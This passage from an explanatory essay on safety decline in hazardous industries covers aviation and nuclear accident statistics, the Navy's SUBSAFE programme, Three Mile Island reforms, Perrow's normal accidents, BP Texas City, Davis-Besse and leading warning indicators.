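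Airbus has an interest in this comparison, since its aircraft made 79 per cent of fourth-generation flights in 2025. It also classes the Boeing 737 MAX, which entered service in 2017, as third-generation because of its older control system. Newer aircraft may also fly more often for airlines with better training and maintenance.

Comparisons between countries suggest that care matters too. Barnett and Reig Torra sorted countries into three groups by safety record. In 2018–2022, the risk per boarding was 36.5 times higher in the worst group than in the best. Airlines everywhere buy from the same few manufacturers, so design alone is unlikely to explain the gap, although poorer countries also tend to have older aircraft and worse airports. Money alone does not seem to explain it either, since the middle group, which included India, Brazil and South Africa, did about as well as the best.

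Aviation is therefore evidence against a general rule that care falls systematically, although the 737 MAX showed that it can still lapse. Airlines have several advantages in maintaining care. They make nearly 40 million flights a year, so even rare faults appear fairly often. They also lose passengers when their aircraft crash. Investigators usually find out why an aircraft crashed, but IATA found that governments had properly completed only 63 per cent of the investigation reports they owed for accidents between 2019 and 2023.

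### Fewer nuclear accidents, but some enormous ones

Nuclear power's record is harder to interpret. *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings* (Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette, 2017) estimates the cost of each of about 175 accidents and incidents at nuclear facilities. Accidents costing more than $20 million became less frequent from the 1970s on, relative to the number of reactors. The rate dropped sharply after Chernobyl in 1986, then levelled off at about 0.003 per reactor per year, or just over one a year worldwide.

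After the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, the median cost of a nuclear event fell by a factor of about 3.5, but the largest accidents became far more expensive. Chernobyl and Fukushima together cost nearly five times as much as the other 173 events combined.

The researchers describe the later costs with a Pareto distribution, in which the chance that an accident costs more than *x* is

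P(cost > *x*) = (*u*/*x*)^*α*,

where *u* is the smallest cost counted, here $20 million, and *α* is between 0.5 and 0.6. If *α* is 0.55, about one accident in 13 costs more than $2 billion and one in 45 costs more than $20 billion. If costs followed a bell curve, accidents a thousand times larger than the smallest would be almost impossible. When *α* is below 1, the formula has no finite average, so the average cost in the record keeps jumping as new disasters arrive. Thirty quiet years would say little about the average cost of an accident over a century.

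Wheatley and colleagues estimate a 50% chance of an accident at least as costly as Fukushima within 60 to 150 years. The estimate excludes improvements made since Fukushima because there was too little data to measure them. The heavier tail also depends on very few events. An earlier version of the paper, Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette (2015), used 59 post-1980 accidents from English-language sources. It suggested that the industry began reporting more small events after Three Mile Island. This could explain some of the fall in the median, but not Chernobyl or Fukushima.

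A later paper with the same lead author, *Analysis of precursor accidents in nuclear power* (Wheatley, Kröger and colleagues, 2018), is more reassuring. It uses near misses to estimate how often a reactor core is damaged. The researchers assign each near miss a probability that further failures would have led to core damage, add up these probabilities, and divide the total by the number of reactor-years of operation. For example, 20 near misses with a 1 per cent chance each, in 1,000 reactor-years, would imply one damaged core per 5,000 reactor-years.

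By this method, the risk at American reactors fell about a hundredfold after Three Mile Island, to less than one damaged core per 10,000 reactor-years. The researchers used that figure as a cautious estimate and assumed that each such accident would cost society $100 billion. On these assumptions, accidents would cost an average of $10 million per reactor per year, or about 0.1 cents per kilowatt-hour, which is several times less than the cost of the harm from fossil fuels.

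The weak point is that the probabilities come from engineers' models. The 2018 paper notes that the NRC's models had missed 30 per cent of the significant American near misses between 2000 and 2010, and that its method may not capture rare disasters beyond what a plant was designed to withstand. *Exploring the limits of safety analysis in complex technological systems* (2012) compared such models with 99 events and found that accidents costing over $1 billion happened about a hundred times as often as the models predicted.

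Reactors probably have fewer accidents than they did in the 1970s, but most of the expected damage comes from disasters too rare for anyone to measure a trend. *Comprehensive Empirical Assessment of Nuclear Power Risks* (Sornette and Ayoub, 2022) attributes 95 per cent of the risk to external factors. At Fukushima, for example, an earthquake and tsunami cut off the power for cooling. If this estimate is right, an operator could run a plant better every year and still leave most of the risk in place.

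### What a list of disasters leaves out

Most of the best-known evidence that organisations become less careful over time comes from accidents, including Challenger, Bhopal and the *Herald of Free Enterprise*. Investigators of each found years of neglected warnings. Accidents alone do not show how often organisations neglect warnings, or how dangerous it is when they do.

Suppose a country has 1,000 chemical plants and ten of them have disasters. Investigators find that nine of the ten had been cutting corners. If 300 of the 1,000 plants were cutting corners, 3 per cent of those had a disaster, against 0.14 per cent of the rest, so cutting corners made a disaster about 21 times as likely. But if 900 were cutting corners, the rate was 1 per cent in both groups and cutting corners made no difference. The investigators' ten reports would be the same in either case, so somebody also has to check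 how many of the 990 plants without disasters were cutting corners.

Even in the first case, 97 per cent of the plants that cut corners had no disaster. The American nuclear industry is a real example of decline without disaster. More than a third of its plants spent time on the NRC's Watch List, and none of those melted down.

Knowing how a story ends also changes how people judge the decisions in it. In 1975 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave people an account of a little-known war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. He told some of them how it had ended, with different groups hearing different endings. Each group tended to rate its own ending as more likely than people who had not been told an ending did, even when asked to ignore what they knew, an effect psychologists call hindsight bias.

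The severity of a patient's injury also affects how experts judge the care. Caplan, Posner and Cheney (1991) asked 112 anaesthetists to judge the care in real cases where a patient had been harmed. They wrote a second version of each case that differed only in whether the injury was temporary or permanent. When they changed a temporary injury to a permanent one, the share of ratings that called the care appropriate fell by 31 percentage points.

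An accident investigator is in a similar position, and can easily mistake ordinary compromises for the drift that Dekker described. Investigations are still useful, and evidence recorded before the accident is much harder to dismiss as hindsight. Thiokol's engineers, for example, objected to Challenger's launch before it happened.

### Thresher

The US Navy built its submarine safety programme after a disaster. It has since kept its submarines safe for decades, despite long quiet periods, tight budgets and constant staff turnover, all of which should make safety decline.

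USS *Thresher* joined the fleet in August 1961. According to the U.S. Navy, it was the fastest, quietest and deepest-diving submarine any navy had received, and its performance persuaded the service to order a large class of similar submarines. After less than a year at sea, it went into the Portsmouth shipyard for an overhaul. On 10 April 1963, it sank during a deep test dive off New England, killing all 129 people aboard.

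The Navy's inquiry concluded that a pipe carrying seawater had probably burst in the engine room. Spray would have damaged electrical equipment and shut down the reactor, leaving the submarine without the power to drive itself upwards. The crew tried to blow water out of the ballast tanks with compressed air, but moisture in the air probably froze and blocked the lines. Some analysts of the sound recordings think an electrical fault came first, but in both accounts several safeguards failed within minutes.

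The shipyard had a warning during the overhaul, when it tested some of the brazed joints in the seawater pipes and found about 14 per cent of them below standard. It left most of the others untested, partly to save time.

### How SUBSAFE works

In December 1963 the US Navy set up a submarine safety programme called SUBSAFE. Designers and engineers reviewed the whole class of submarines, and the Navy developed its methods for about a decade before issuing a full requirements manual in 1974, according to NAVSEA, the command that builds and maintains its ships.

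The programme covers only what keeps the sea out and what brings the submarine back to the surface if water gets in. It does not cover weapons, navigation or crew comfort. This narrow scope probably helps the programme last, because staff can see why each rule exists and the Navy has the resources to enforce all of them.

The builder must provide evidence from measurements, tests or inspections that the material and work for every part within that boundary meet the requirements. If a weld looks sound but its test record is missing, the Navy treats it as uncertified. Missing data is therefore a reason to stay in port, the opposite of how managers treated it before Challenger's launch.

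Auditors examine each new submarine before its sea trials. Certification can lapse afterwards, so the Navy controls any later work on a certified system. Workers who open one have to record what they disturbed and prove they restored it. Since 1969, crews and shipyards have also had to carry out scheduled inspections, and a submarine that falls behind can lose permission to dive to its full depth. A second kind of audit checks whether shipyards and other facilities follow the programme's procedures. According to slides by the U.S. Navy, shipyards inspect their own work, local government officials check the shipyards, and headquarters audits both.

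The programme also divides authority three ways. A programme manager is responsible for the submarine's cost and schedule. An independent technical authority decides which designs and repairs are acceptable, and a separate safety office checks that people have followed the rules. The manager can choose among the acceptable options but cannot approve an unacceptable one to save money. *Statement of Rear Admiral Paul E. Sullivan* (Sullivan, 2003) explained the programme to Congress after the Columbia accident. At the time, Sullivan ran the office that sets the programme's technical requirements.

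Everyone who works on the programme, from new workers to three-star admirals, has to take training every year and pass a test. In its training slides, the U.S. Navy explains that it checks so much because "an honest mistake can kill you just as dead as malpractice". Much of the training is about the 1963 *Thresher* disaster, which teaches its lesson to people who never experienced it, few of whom were alive at the time.

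The Navy has also had to fix the programme itself. In 1984 it ordered a review of whether discipline had slipped, and in 1985 it set up an independent safety and quality office.

### The record since 1963

The US Navy lost 16 submarines outside combat between 1915 and 1963. J. Clarke Orzalli, a retired rear admiral who chaired the oversight committee for SUBSAFE, the Navy's submarine safety programme, writes that the Navy lost one submarine in the programme's first 50 years. He adds that this submarine, USS *Scorpion*, was not SUBSAFE-certified.

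Most of the 16 lost submarines were early or wartime vessels, so the long-run comparison overstates the programme's effect. A comparison starting in 1945 is fairer. Three submarines sank in the 18 years to 1963. At that rate, about eight more would have sunk in the next 50 years, but only one did, and chance is very unlikely to explain the difference. Other changes may explain part of it, because two of the three lost by 1963 were diesel submarines, which the Navy was replacing anyway, and its crews and designs also improved for other reasons. However, modern submarines were not automatically safe, since the Soviet and Russian navies lost at least four nuclear submarines at sea between 1970 and 2000.

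The submarine *Scorpion* sank in May 1968 with 99 men aboard, after the Navy had put off the work needed to certify it. Its loss is weaker evidence that certification prevents sinkings than it first appears, because nobody has established why it sank. If a torpedo or a battery exploded, as some investigators believe, certification might not have saved it.

Better evidence comes from 2005, when the SUBSAFE-certified submarine USS *San Francisco* hit an undersea mountain at high speed. One sailor died of his injuries, but the hull held and the crew surfaced the submarine. SUBSAFE does not cover navigation errors, which caused the accident, but the systems it protects worked.

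The programme's checks have also failed badly. From 1985 to 2017, a metallurgist at a foundry in Washington state falsified strength tests on steel castings for submarine hulls, affecting more than 240 batches. The programme relies on written evidence, which can be falsified, and audits missed the fraud for three decades until a colleague at the foundry noticed altered records. No submarine is known to have failed because of the castings, perhaps because designers had left generous margins.

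The Navy's programme is harder to copy than to describe. NASA (2002) completed an interim study of the Navy's methods in December 2002, six weeks before the space shuttle Columbia broke up. The study listed clear requirements, very few waivers, independent checks and a strong emphasis on past failures.

### After Three Mile Island

American nuclear regulation also became stricter after an accident. On 28 March 1979, a relief valve at Three Mile Island's Unit 2 stuck open and let cooling water escape. Misleading instrument readings led the operators to think the system held too much water, so they cut back the emergency supply. About half of the core melted, although little radiation escaped. The same kind of valve had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio 18 months earlier. Operators there had recognised the problem in time, but nobody had passed the lesson on effectively.

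*Optimal Response to Shift in Regulatory Regime* (Rust and Rothwell, 1995) describes nuclear regulation before the Three Mile Island accident as "soft". Officials at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission believed that built-in safety features made a serious accident practically impossible, so they saw little need for intrusive checks. After the accident, the agency required better operator training, changes to control rooms and cooling systems, and more inspections. It also became more willing to shut plants down. Within the year, the industry set up its own inspection body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations.

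The average number of unplanned automatic shutdowns per plant fell from 7.4 in 1980 to 1.6 in 1990. The average time between unplanned outages rose from 26 days to 53, with the largest gains at the plants that had performed worst. Most of these were the same reactors with new equipment added, so the improvement looks more like the result of greater care than of a change in technology.

Rust and Rothwell are cautious about the cause, because operators were also gaining experience and equipment was improving. Outages became rarer but longer, so the share of time plants spent in forced shutdowns rose. Severe accidents are too rare to settle the question. In 1986 the NRC estimated a 12 per cent chance of a severe accident at an American plant in the next 20 years. None happened, which was the likely result even if the estimate was right.

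Rust and Rothwell calculate that the reforms removed more than 90 per cent of the profit owners could expect from their existing plants. Owners later recovered some of it, as plants that had run at about 60 per cent of capacity in the 1980s reached 80 to 90 per cent after 2000. Safety and output seem to have risen together in the long run.

SUBSAFE and the nuclear reforms show that people can become careful again and stay careful for decades, but in both cases they did so only after an accident. Learning from a first accident is tolerable when it kills 129 people or destroys one reactor, but it doesn't help with a technology whose first serious accident nobody can repair.

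### Can complex systems be made reliable?

The sociologist Charles Perrow drew a darker lesson from Three Mile Island. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), he argued that systems that are both interactively complex and tightly coupled will have serious accidents however well people run them. A system is interactively complex if its parts can affect each other in ways that designers did not foresee and operators cannot see. It is tightly coupled if one failure leads quickly to the next, leaving little chance to intervene. A university is complex but loosely coupled, so a problem in one department rarely spreads before someone fixes it. Perrow considered a nuclear plant both complex and tightly coupled.

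Perrow thought that no organisation could manage both unexpected interactions and tight coupling well. Unexpected interactions require people on the spot who are free to improvise, but tight coupling leaves no time for that and so requires central control and strict procedures. Adding safeguards may not help, because every extra alarm or valve can interact with the other parts. He wanted to abandon nuclear power and nuclear weapons, but thought that society could tolerate and improve aircraft and chemical plants.

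One night in 1985, a pump stopped at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant. Within twenty minutes, there were twelve separate equipment malfunctions, including several with a common cause, according to a passage quoted in Astral Codex Ten's *Your Book Review*. Operators had also made mistakes, and the reactor's cooling water was heating up by four degrees a minute. But staff ran to the pump rooms, restarted the water supply by hand and prevented a meltdown.

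A group at the University of California, Berkeley, including Todd La Porte, Gene Rochlin and Karlene Roberts, focused on recoveries like this one. They studied aircraft carriers, air traffic control and a nuclear plant, all of which had very few serious accidents despite dangerous, fast-moving work. These high-reliability organisations, as the group called them, trained constantly, duplicated important jobs and rewarded people for reporting mistakes. They also seemed to solve Perrow's dilemma by switching between ways of working. A carrier, for example, has a strict hierarchy, but during flight operations even a junior sailor on deck can stop a landing.

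The Berkeley researchers chose organisations that had succeeded, the opposite bias to that of a list of disasters, so they may have missed others that had the same habits and failed. Aircraft carriers also practise their most dangerous task hundreds of times a week, while the operators of a nuclear plant may never face a real emergency.

The political scientist Scott Sagan compared normal accident theory and high reliability theory in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), using the American nuclear arsenal. The military had enormous budgets, strict discipline and obvious reasons to be careful, so if any organisation could achieve high reliability, it should have. No weapon had detonated by accident, which seemed to favour high reliability theory, but the archives contained many close calls.

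During the Cuban missile crisis in October 1962, a guard at a base in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at a figure climbing the fence, probably a bear, and set off a sabotage alarm. At a base in Wisconsin, faulty wiring turned the alarm into an order for fighters armed with nuclear weapons to take off. Pilots were preparing to go when an officer drove onto the runway and stopped them. Three days later, a radar station in New Jersey wrongly reported a missile launched from Cuba because operators were running a test tape just as a satellite appeared over the horizon.

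Sagan concluded that Perrow's theory explained the evidence better. Some of the false alarms came from the warning systems themselves, so duplicating safeguards had created new dangers. Commanders also had reasons to play down embarrassing mistakes, which limited what the organisation learned. La Porte replied that his group had never claimed to know how to prevent all accidents, and that Sagan had exaggerated the differences between the two theories.

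The disagreement is hard to settle because neither theory predicts how often accidents should occur. Perrow's supporters can count every near miss as an accident that nearly happened, while the Berkeley group can count it as a successful recovery. Aviation is the best evidence against a strong version of Perrow's view, since aircraft are complex and tightly coupled yet have become about 39 times safer. His more modest claim, that even careful people cannot reduce the risk to zero, is well supported. Whether the remaining risk is acceptable depends on how much damage one accident can do.

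### Institutions that renew care

One response is to build institutions that keep renewing their attention to safety before an accident forces them to. *Ensuring Robust National Nuclear Safety Systems* (2017), by an expert group at the International Atomic Energy Agency, applies the idea of layers of protection to organisations. The three layers are the industry, the regulator, and outsiders such as parliament, the press and the public. Each should be independent, competent and willing to challenge the others, so that if one becomes complacent, the others notice.

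Before Fukushima, Japan had an operator, a regulator and outsiders to check the safety of its nuclear plants, as well as a 2007 review by international experts, but these did not prevent the accident. According to the IAEA group, organisations across the country shared a basic assumption that the plants were safe, so they did not challenge it. The assumption was a common-cause failure because it disabled the operator, the regulator and the outsiders together.

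SUBSAFE avoids some of this by requiring proof on a fixed schedule, regardless of what anyone assumes. But few regulators have its single owner, narrow purpose and budget that does not depend on profit. In its audits of national aviation authorities, ICAO finds the greatest weaknesses in resolving known problems, keeping enough qualified staff and carrying out regular inspections, which are the parts of oversight that cost money every year.

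### Designs that need little care

Designers can also make a technology safer by making it depend less on people. A nuclear reactor still produces heat after it shuts down, initially about 6 or 7 per cent of full power, and ordinary plants need pumps and electricity to remove it. Newer designs rely on gravity and natural circulation instead. The American AP1000, for example, has a large tank of water above the reactor and can cool itself for 72 hours without operators or outside power.

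Engineers can directly test some designs that are meant to stay safe without active safeguards. In April 1986, three weeks before a reactor at Chernobyl exploded during a test, a team in Idaho tested a small experimental reactor called EBR-II. They disabled its automatic shutdown and switched off its main cooling pumps at full power. As the reactor heated up, its parts expanded, which slowed the nuclear reaction until it almost stopped. The test caused no damage.

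Passive cooling still needs some care. Valves have to open, tanks have to be full, and natural circulation is weak enough that trapped gas or debris can stop it. People have little reason to learn how a safeguard fails when it seems to work without them. Fukushima's oldest reactor had an earlier kind of passive cooling system. Its valves closed when the tsunami knocked out the control power, and operators were slow to realise that it was not working. None of those on shift had ever used it.

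Design changes also reach old plants slowly, if at all. In *The ETH Zurich curated nuclear events database*, Ayoub, Stankovski and colleagues classified 1,250 nuclear events. They found that design faults were the main reason safety systems proved unreliable, and that human and organisational factors also contributed heavily. Better designs should help with both, but Sornette and Ayoub estimate that even with new designs that address external hazards, the world's reactors would still have about one Fukushima-scale accident every 300 years.

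Deep repositories for nuclear waste take the idea furthest, because the waste stays dangerous for longer than any institution has lasted. Finland's repository at Olkiluoto is more than 400 metres down in ancient bedrock. Its planners intend to put spent fuel in copper canisters, pack clay around them and fill in the tunnels. After that, the site should need no guards, pumping or repairs.

Until a repository closes, however, its safety still depends on careful work and maintenance. In February 2014, a drum of waste burst at a repository in the salt beds of New Mexico and released radiation underground. Workers at Los Alamos had packed the drum with organic cat litter instead of mineral litter, and the organic litter reacted with the waste. Investigators also found poor maintenance and a weak safety culture at the repository, which stopped taking waste for almost three years.

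A sealed design is hard to correct if its designers were wrong. Between 1967 and 1978, West Germany put about 126,000 drums of radioactive waste in Asse, an old salt mine, and salt water has since been leaking into it. The German government now plans to remove the drums, which will take decades and cost billions of euros. Institutions can respond to such a mistake if they still exist and are still paying attention. A passive design is the better choice where engineers understand the hazard well and can test the design against it, and where the hazard is likely to outlast people's willingness to monitor it.

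## Warning signs of decline

Most hazardous technologies still depend on people's care, and the early signs that this care is slipping are small, such as late inspections or staff who have stopped speaking up. These signs are easy to misread, but waiting for accidents is a poor alternative, because a plant with several layers of protection may not have an accident until the last layer is gone.

### Five stages

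The International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group (INSAG) advises the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency. In IAEA's *Management of Operational Safety in Nuclear Power Plants* (1999), usually called INSAG-13, the group described how plants typically decline:

| Stage | What an observer could see |
|---|---|
| Over-confidence | Good past results, praise from outside reviewers, and unjustified self-satisfaction |
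| Complacency | Minor events begin, and staff do too little to understand them. Oversight weakens, and managers delay or cancel some improvements |
| Denial | Minor events increase and more significant ones begin, but managers treat them as isolated. They tend to reject critical audits and leave corrective work unfinished |
| Danger | A few potentially severe events occur. Managers and staff dismiss criticism as biased, and oversight staff are often afraid to bring bad news |
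| Collapse | Everyone can see the problems. The regulator steps in, and the owner usually has to replace the management and pay for a long recovery |

INSAG wanted plants to recognise a decline during the first two stages, or early in the third at the latest. After that, the people who would have to correct the problems no longer accept that the problems exist. Late correction also costs far more, as Millstone's owner found.

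INSAG admitted that the first signs of decline "tend to be ambiguous or hard to interpret", and that by the time the signals are clear it is often too late. A plant whose operators are over-confident has good results and good reviews, just as a well-run plant does.

Recognizing decline early sometimes limits the damage. INSAG described a plant whose regulator noticed falling performance and warned the owner about a year before a full evaluation in 1997. The evaluators found ineffective leadership and weak procedures, but the equipment had not deteriorated much. They attributed much of this to the plant's robust design and the fact that it was fairly new, but also to the decline having been short.

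The five stages come from experience with plants that got into trouble. INSAG did not count the plants that became complacent and then recovered on their own, so the stages are more useful for recognizing decline than for predicting what will happen next.

### What the injury rate missed at Texas City

On 23 March 2005, operators at BP's refinery in Texas City, Texas, overfilled a distillation tower with flammable liquid while restarting a unit. Emergency valves opened and sent the liquid to a drum whose chimney was open to the air. The liquid shot out of the top and caught fire, and the explosions killed 15 people and injured 180. All of the dead were in or around trailers that BP had placed near the unit for contractors, according to *The 20th Anniversary of the 2005 Fatal BP America Refinery Explosion* by the Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board (CSB), a federal agency that investigates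 chemical accidents.

BP's managers watched the refinery's injury rate more closely than any other safety measure. It had been improving, but it left out deaths. According to CSB's *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007), the site reported a "best ever" injury rate to a senior executive in July 2004. Three workers died in accidents at the site that year. Six days before the explosion, the site's leader told supervisors that safety performance so far in 2005 might also be the best ever.

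Other figures were getting worse. The refinery recorded 399 leaks and other losses of containment in 2002 and 607 in 2004. Its managers aimed to complete 90 per cent of the actions meant to prevent fires, explosions and toxic releases. They completed 95 per cent in 2002 but 79 per cent in 2004, after BP had dropped this measure from its bonus formula. By the end of 2004 the refinery had completed only a third of the actions from its own incident investigations.

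A refinery's injury rate can fall while its risk of an explosion rises. The rate mostly counts falls, trips, vehicle accidents and similar mishaps, which usually hurt one person at a time. Gloves, handrails and seat belts prevent many of them. Preventing explosions is part of what engineers call process safety, which depends on sound pipes, working alarms and operators who understand the process.

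After the explosion, BP set up an independent panel led by James Baker, a former US Secretary of State. The panel concluded that BP had wrongly taken falling injury rates as evidence that process safety was acceptable at its five American refineries (BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel, 2007). It added that other companies had made the same mistake.

The panel also found that by the time figures reached the head of the refining and marketing business, they no longer showed individual refineries. If 30 per cent of inspections were overdue at one refinery and 2 per cent at each of four others of the same size, the combined figure would be 7.6 per cent, which would give a senior manager little reason to suspect that one site was in serious trouble.

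Texas City fits INSAG's stages only partly, because its managers listened to criticism and its safety staff spoke up. In January 2005 the managers accepted a consultant's survey of 1,080 employees, which described exceptional fear of a catastrophe. The site's own 2005 business plan warned that the refinery would probably kill someone within 12 to 18 months. But managers responded mainly by enforcing work rules, which did little about worn pipes and broken instruments. CSB investigators learned that BP executives had considered intervening further and decided against it because injury rates had improved.

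The two inquiries differed somewhat on funding. The CSB reported that the refinery's maintenance spending fell by 41 per cent during the 1990s, and that an internal BP study had linked the plant's poor condition to such cuts. The BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel lacked enough information to say whether BP had ever deliberately withheld safety funding to save money, though it thought the company had not always provided enough. A warning sign such as a rising number of leaks can show that care is declining without showing why.

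### Leading and lagging indicators

Safety specialists often describe BP's mistake as relying on lagging indicators, such as accident rates, which measure harm that has already happened. Leading indicators, such as the number of overdue inspections, measure the state of the safeguards before harm occurs. The CSB repeated the common comparison that managing safety by lagging indicators alone is like driving while looking only in the rear-view mirror.

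In *Thinking about process safety indicators*, the Australian sociologist Andrew Hopkins (2009) argued that the main problem with BP's injury rate was that it measured the wrong kind of safety. He thought it mattered much less that the rate was a lagging measure, one that counts failures after they happen. He noted that nobody in aviation would judge the risk of a crash by how often an airline's staff get hurt at work. The Baker panel itself wanted BP to track a combined count of fires, explosions, leaks and process-related injuries, which is also largely a lagging measure.

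Hopkins judges a safety indicator by whether the events it counts happen often enough to give a meaningful rate. An industry regulator can learn from annual deaths, but a single site may go many years without one, so its managers have to count something more frequent. The Texas City refinery had hundreds of leaks a year, which was enough to show a trend, although leaks are hard to classify as either leading or lagging indicators.

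He also showed that one safeguard can produce several different figures. A plant can record how many of its alarms staff tested on time, how many failed the test, and how many failed when the plant needed them. Staff who test every alarm on schedule may still find that a fifth of them do not work, while staff who are months behind may have alarms that all work. The share of tests done on time measures effort, so managers also need the test results.

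In 2010 the American Petroleum Institute published a standard that sorts process safety indicators into four tiers. The first tier covers the more serious leaks and the second covers less serious ones, and both are suitable for public reporting. The third covers demands on safety systems and the fourth covers the quality of everyday safety work, and both are for use within a site. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board reports that BP later began tracking fires, explosions, leaks and overdue inspections. Companies now have much better measures of process safety than the injury rate, but these help only if someone acts on them.

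### The hole at Davis-Besse

In March 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio found a hole about the size of an American football in the steel lid of the reactor vessel. Coolant containing boric acid had leaked through cracks where the control rod mechanisms pass through the lid, and the acid had eaten through six inches of steel. Only a stainless-steel lining three-eighths of an inch thick still held back the high-pressure coolant, according to *Using Cultural "Warning Flags" within the Office for Nuclear Regulation* (Sugden, 2024).

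The plant's performance indicators had given little sign of trouble. They included unplanned shutdowns and the availability of safety systems, and a corroding lid affects neither until it breaks. The lid was a safeguard, but no indicator measured its thickness.

Signs that the reactor was leaking also appeared elsewhere in the plant, but staff treated them largely as maintenance chores. Boric acid and rust clogged the filters on radiation monitors, so staff had to change them every other day instead of about once a month. Acid deposits also coated the air coolers, which workers cleaned repeatedly. Deposits on the lid itself prevented a full inspection, and the owner had for years put off cutting larger openings that would have made the lid easier to clean and examine.

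The regulator also missed chances to find the hole. In August 2001 the NRC asked the plants most likely to have cracks to inspect for them by the end of the year. Davis-Besse's owner wanted to wait until the plant's spring refuelling shutdown. NRC staff were worried about cracks and did not know about the hole. They drafted an order to close the plant, but then agreed to let it run until 16 February 2002.

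The NRC later concluded that it had failed to connect information it already had. Its inspectors knew about the filters and the coolers, and specialists elsewhere in the agency knew that leaking boric acid can corrode steel quickly. Together, these observations justified removing the deposits and looking underneath, even though none of them alone proved that the lid was in danger.

Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation has built a system to collect its inspectors' scattered observations. Inspectors sort them under nine "warning flags", including overconfidence, missed learning and poorly managed change. In a trial, about 20 inspectors covering two licensed sites recorded around 30 observations a month, good and bad. After six months, five of the inspectors grouped the observations on wall charts to look for patterns. The regulator now uses the results to help decide how much attention a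 site needs.

Sugden reports that inspectors became more alert to problems of culture and leadership. The trial did not test whether the flags predict poor performance, and inspectors recorded nothing under some flags. But the method addresses what went wrong at the NRC, where different people held different pieces of the evidence.

### Eight signs and how they mislead

The signs below come mainly from nuclear guidance and the Texas City inquiries, and each can give a false impression by itself.

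| Sign | What it measures | Link in the argument | How it misleads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overdue tests | How far inspection has fallen behind | Latent faults are building up | Late equipment may work, and punctual tests may find many failures |
| Repeated waivers | How often a plant runs outside its rules | A clean record is loosening standards | The rule may be a bad one, and a plant that ignores it needs no waiver |
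| Workarounds | The gap between procedures and practice | Everyday work is drifting | Some improve on a poor procedure, and staff stop noticing the rest |
| Repeat events | Whether repairs dealt with the cause | The organisation has stopped learning | Better records make old problems easier to recognise |
| Loss of key staff | How much experience remains | Expertise is disappearing | Staff numbers can hold steady while beginners replace experts |
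| Fewer near-miss reports | Close calls that staff choose to report | People may be hiding bad news | There may really be fewer close calls |
| Rejected audits | Whether managers accept criticism | Confidence has become denial | An audit can be wrong, and managers can accept one and do nothing |
| Silent oversight staff | Whether bad news reaches the top | Outside checks have weakened | There may be nothing to report |

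Requests to waive a safety rule are the strongest warning sign when they come late. The IAEA's *Developing Safety Culture in Nuclear Activities* (1998) warns about operators who ask for an exemption just before restarting a reactor. The regulator then has to choose between granting it and stopping production, which draws attention away from the poor planning that caused the problem. But frequent requests may also mean the rule needs changing, so the guide recommends reviewing the rule as well as the plant.

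Workarounds can spread. IAEA's *Key Practical Issues in Strengthening Safety Culture* explains that staff take shortcuts when they cannot see the point of a procedure. If they get used to bypassing minor rules, they may soon stop seeing the vital ones as rules that must never be broken. A plant can slow this by removing useless rules and writing the rest with the people who have to follow them.

A safety department's silence is the hardest sign to interpret, because the department may have nothing to complain about. An outsider can ask when it last delayed a restart or objected in writing to a manager's decision. If a large, complicated plant has no example from the past few years, its safety department is probably not doing much checking.

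The signs are more reliable in combination. Late tests are worrying if many of them also fail. The departure of experts matters more if repeat events increase soon afterwards, since that suggests their replacements understand the equipment less well. Comparing a plant with others of similar age and design also helps.

### Reading near-miss reports

The number of near-miss reports depends on how many near misses occur and what share of them people report. Suppose a plant has 100 near misses one year and staff report 60 per cent of them. The next year it has 150, but managers have begun to punish mistakes and staff report only 30 per cent. Reports fall from 60 to 45 even though the plant has become more dangerous.

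INSAG recommended encouraging a rise in reports of problems. A manager who sets a target for reducing them will probably get fewer reports whether or not the plant becomes safer, so a fall in reports doesn't show that safety has improved. The fall in NASA's anomaly reports before its two shuttle disasters was ambiguous in the same way.

At Texas City, the drum that overflowed in 2005 belonged to a system with eight earlier incidents. BP investigated only two of them as safety incidents, and three did not appear in any of its databases. In more than three-quarters of the tower's start-ups over the previous five years, the liquid had risen above the range of its gauge. The CSB found that operators did not report this and that managers did not look at the computer records that showed it.

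Managers can check whether staff are reporting problems by comparing their reports with automatic records, which do not depend on anyone's willingness to report. If the computer recorded 20 start-ups with too much liquid and staff reported two, staff are reporting a tenth of such events. Managers can also compare reports of minor events with the number of events that are hard to hide, such as fires. If reports of small leaks fall by half while the number of fires stays the same, people have probably become less willing to report.

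### How well the signs predict accidents

Most of the statistical evidence concerns safety climate, meaning how much priority employees think their organisation gives to safety. Researchers measure it with questionnaires and compare the answers with injury records. *The Relationship Between Safety Climate and Safety Performance* (Clarke, 2006) combined earlier studies and found only a weak link with accidents overall. The link was more consistent in studies that measured the climate first and the accidents afterwards, which is the order needed to test a warning sign.

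Christian, Bradley and colleagues (2009), in *Workplace Safety*, found a stronger link when researchers averaged a work group's answers instead of using each person's separately. This makes sense because one worker's opinion may reflect a bad week or a dislike of the supervisor.

But accidents also shape employees' opinions about safety. *Safety Climate and Injuries* (Beus, Payne and colleagues, 2010) found that past injuries predicted an organisation's safety climate better than the climate predicted later injuries, so a poor survey result may partly reflect harm that has already happened. Safety climate also predicted injuries less well over longer periods. Of the topics the surveys covered, employees' view of management's commitment to safety predicted injuries most reliably.

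Correlations between safety climate and injuries in this research are often about 0.2 to 0.4. A correlation of 0.3 means that differences in safety climate account for about 9 per cent of the variation in injuries. That is useful for comparing hundreds of workplaces, but not for predicting whether a particular one is about to have an accident. These studies also mostly count ordinary workplace injuries, the measure that misled BP.

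*Exploring the Relationship Between Safety Culture and Safety Performance in U.S. Nuclear Power Operations* (Morrow, Koves and Barnes, 2014) used a survey of nearly 2,900 employees at 63 nuclear plant sites, almost all of those in the country. It compared their answers with records of plant performance, such as unplanned shutdowns. Sites with better survey results tended to have better records in the same year, but the connection with later performance was less certain. None of the sites had a major accident, so the study could not test whether the survey predicts one.

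Because serious accidents are rare, even a good warning sign can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose that 5 of 500 plants are heading for a serious accident, and that a sign appears at four of them but also at 10 per cent of the other 495. Inspectors would then find it at about 54 plants, of which only about one in 13 would be heading for an accident. The sign would be well worth following up, but closing every plant that showed it would mean closing about 50 unnecessarily.

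### Critical slowing down

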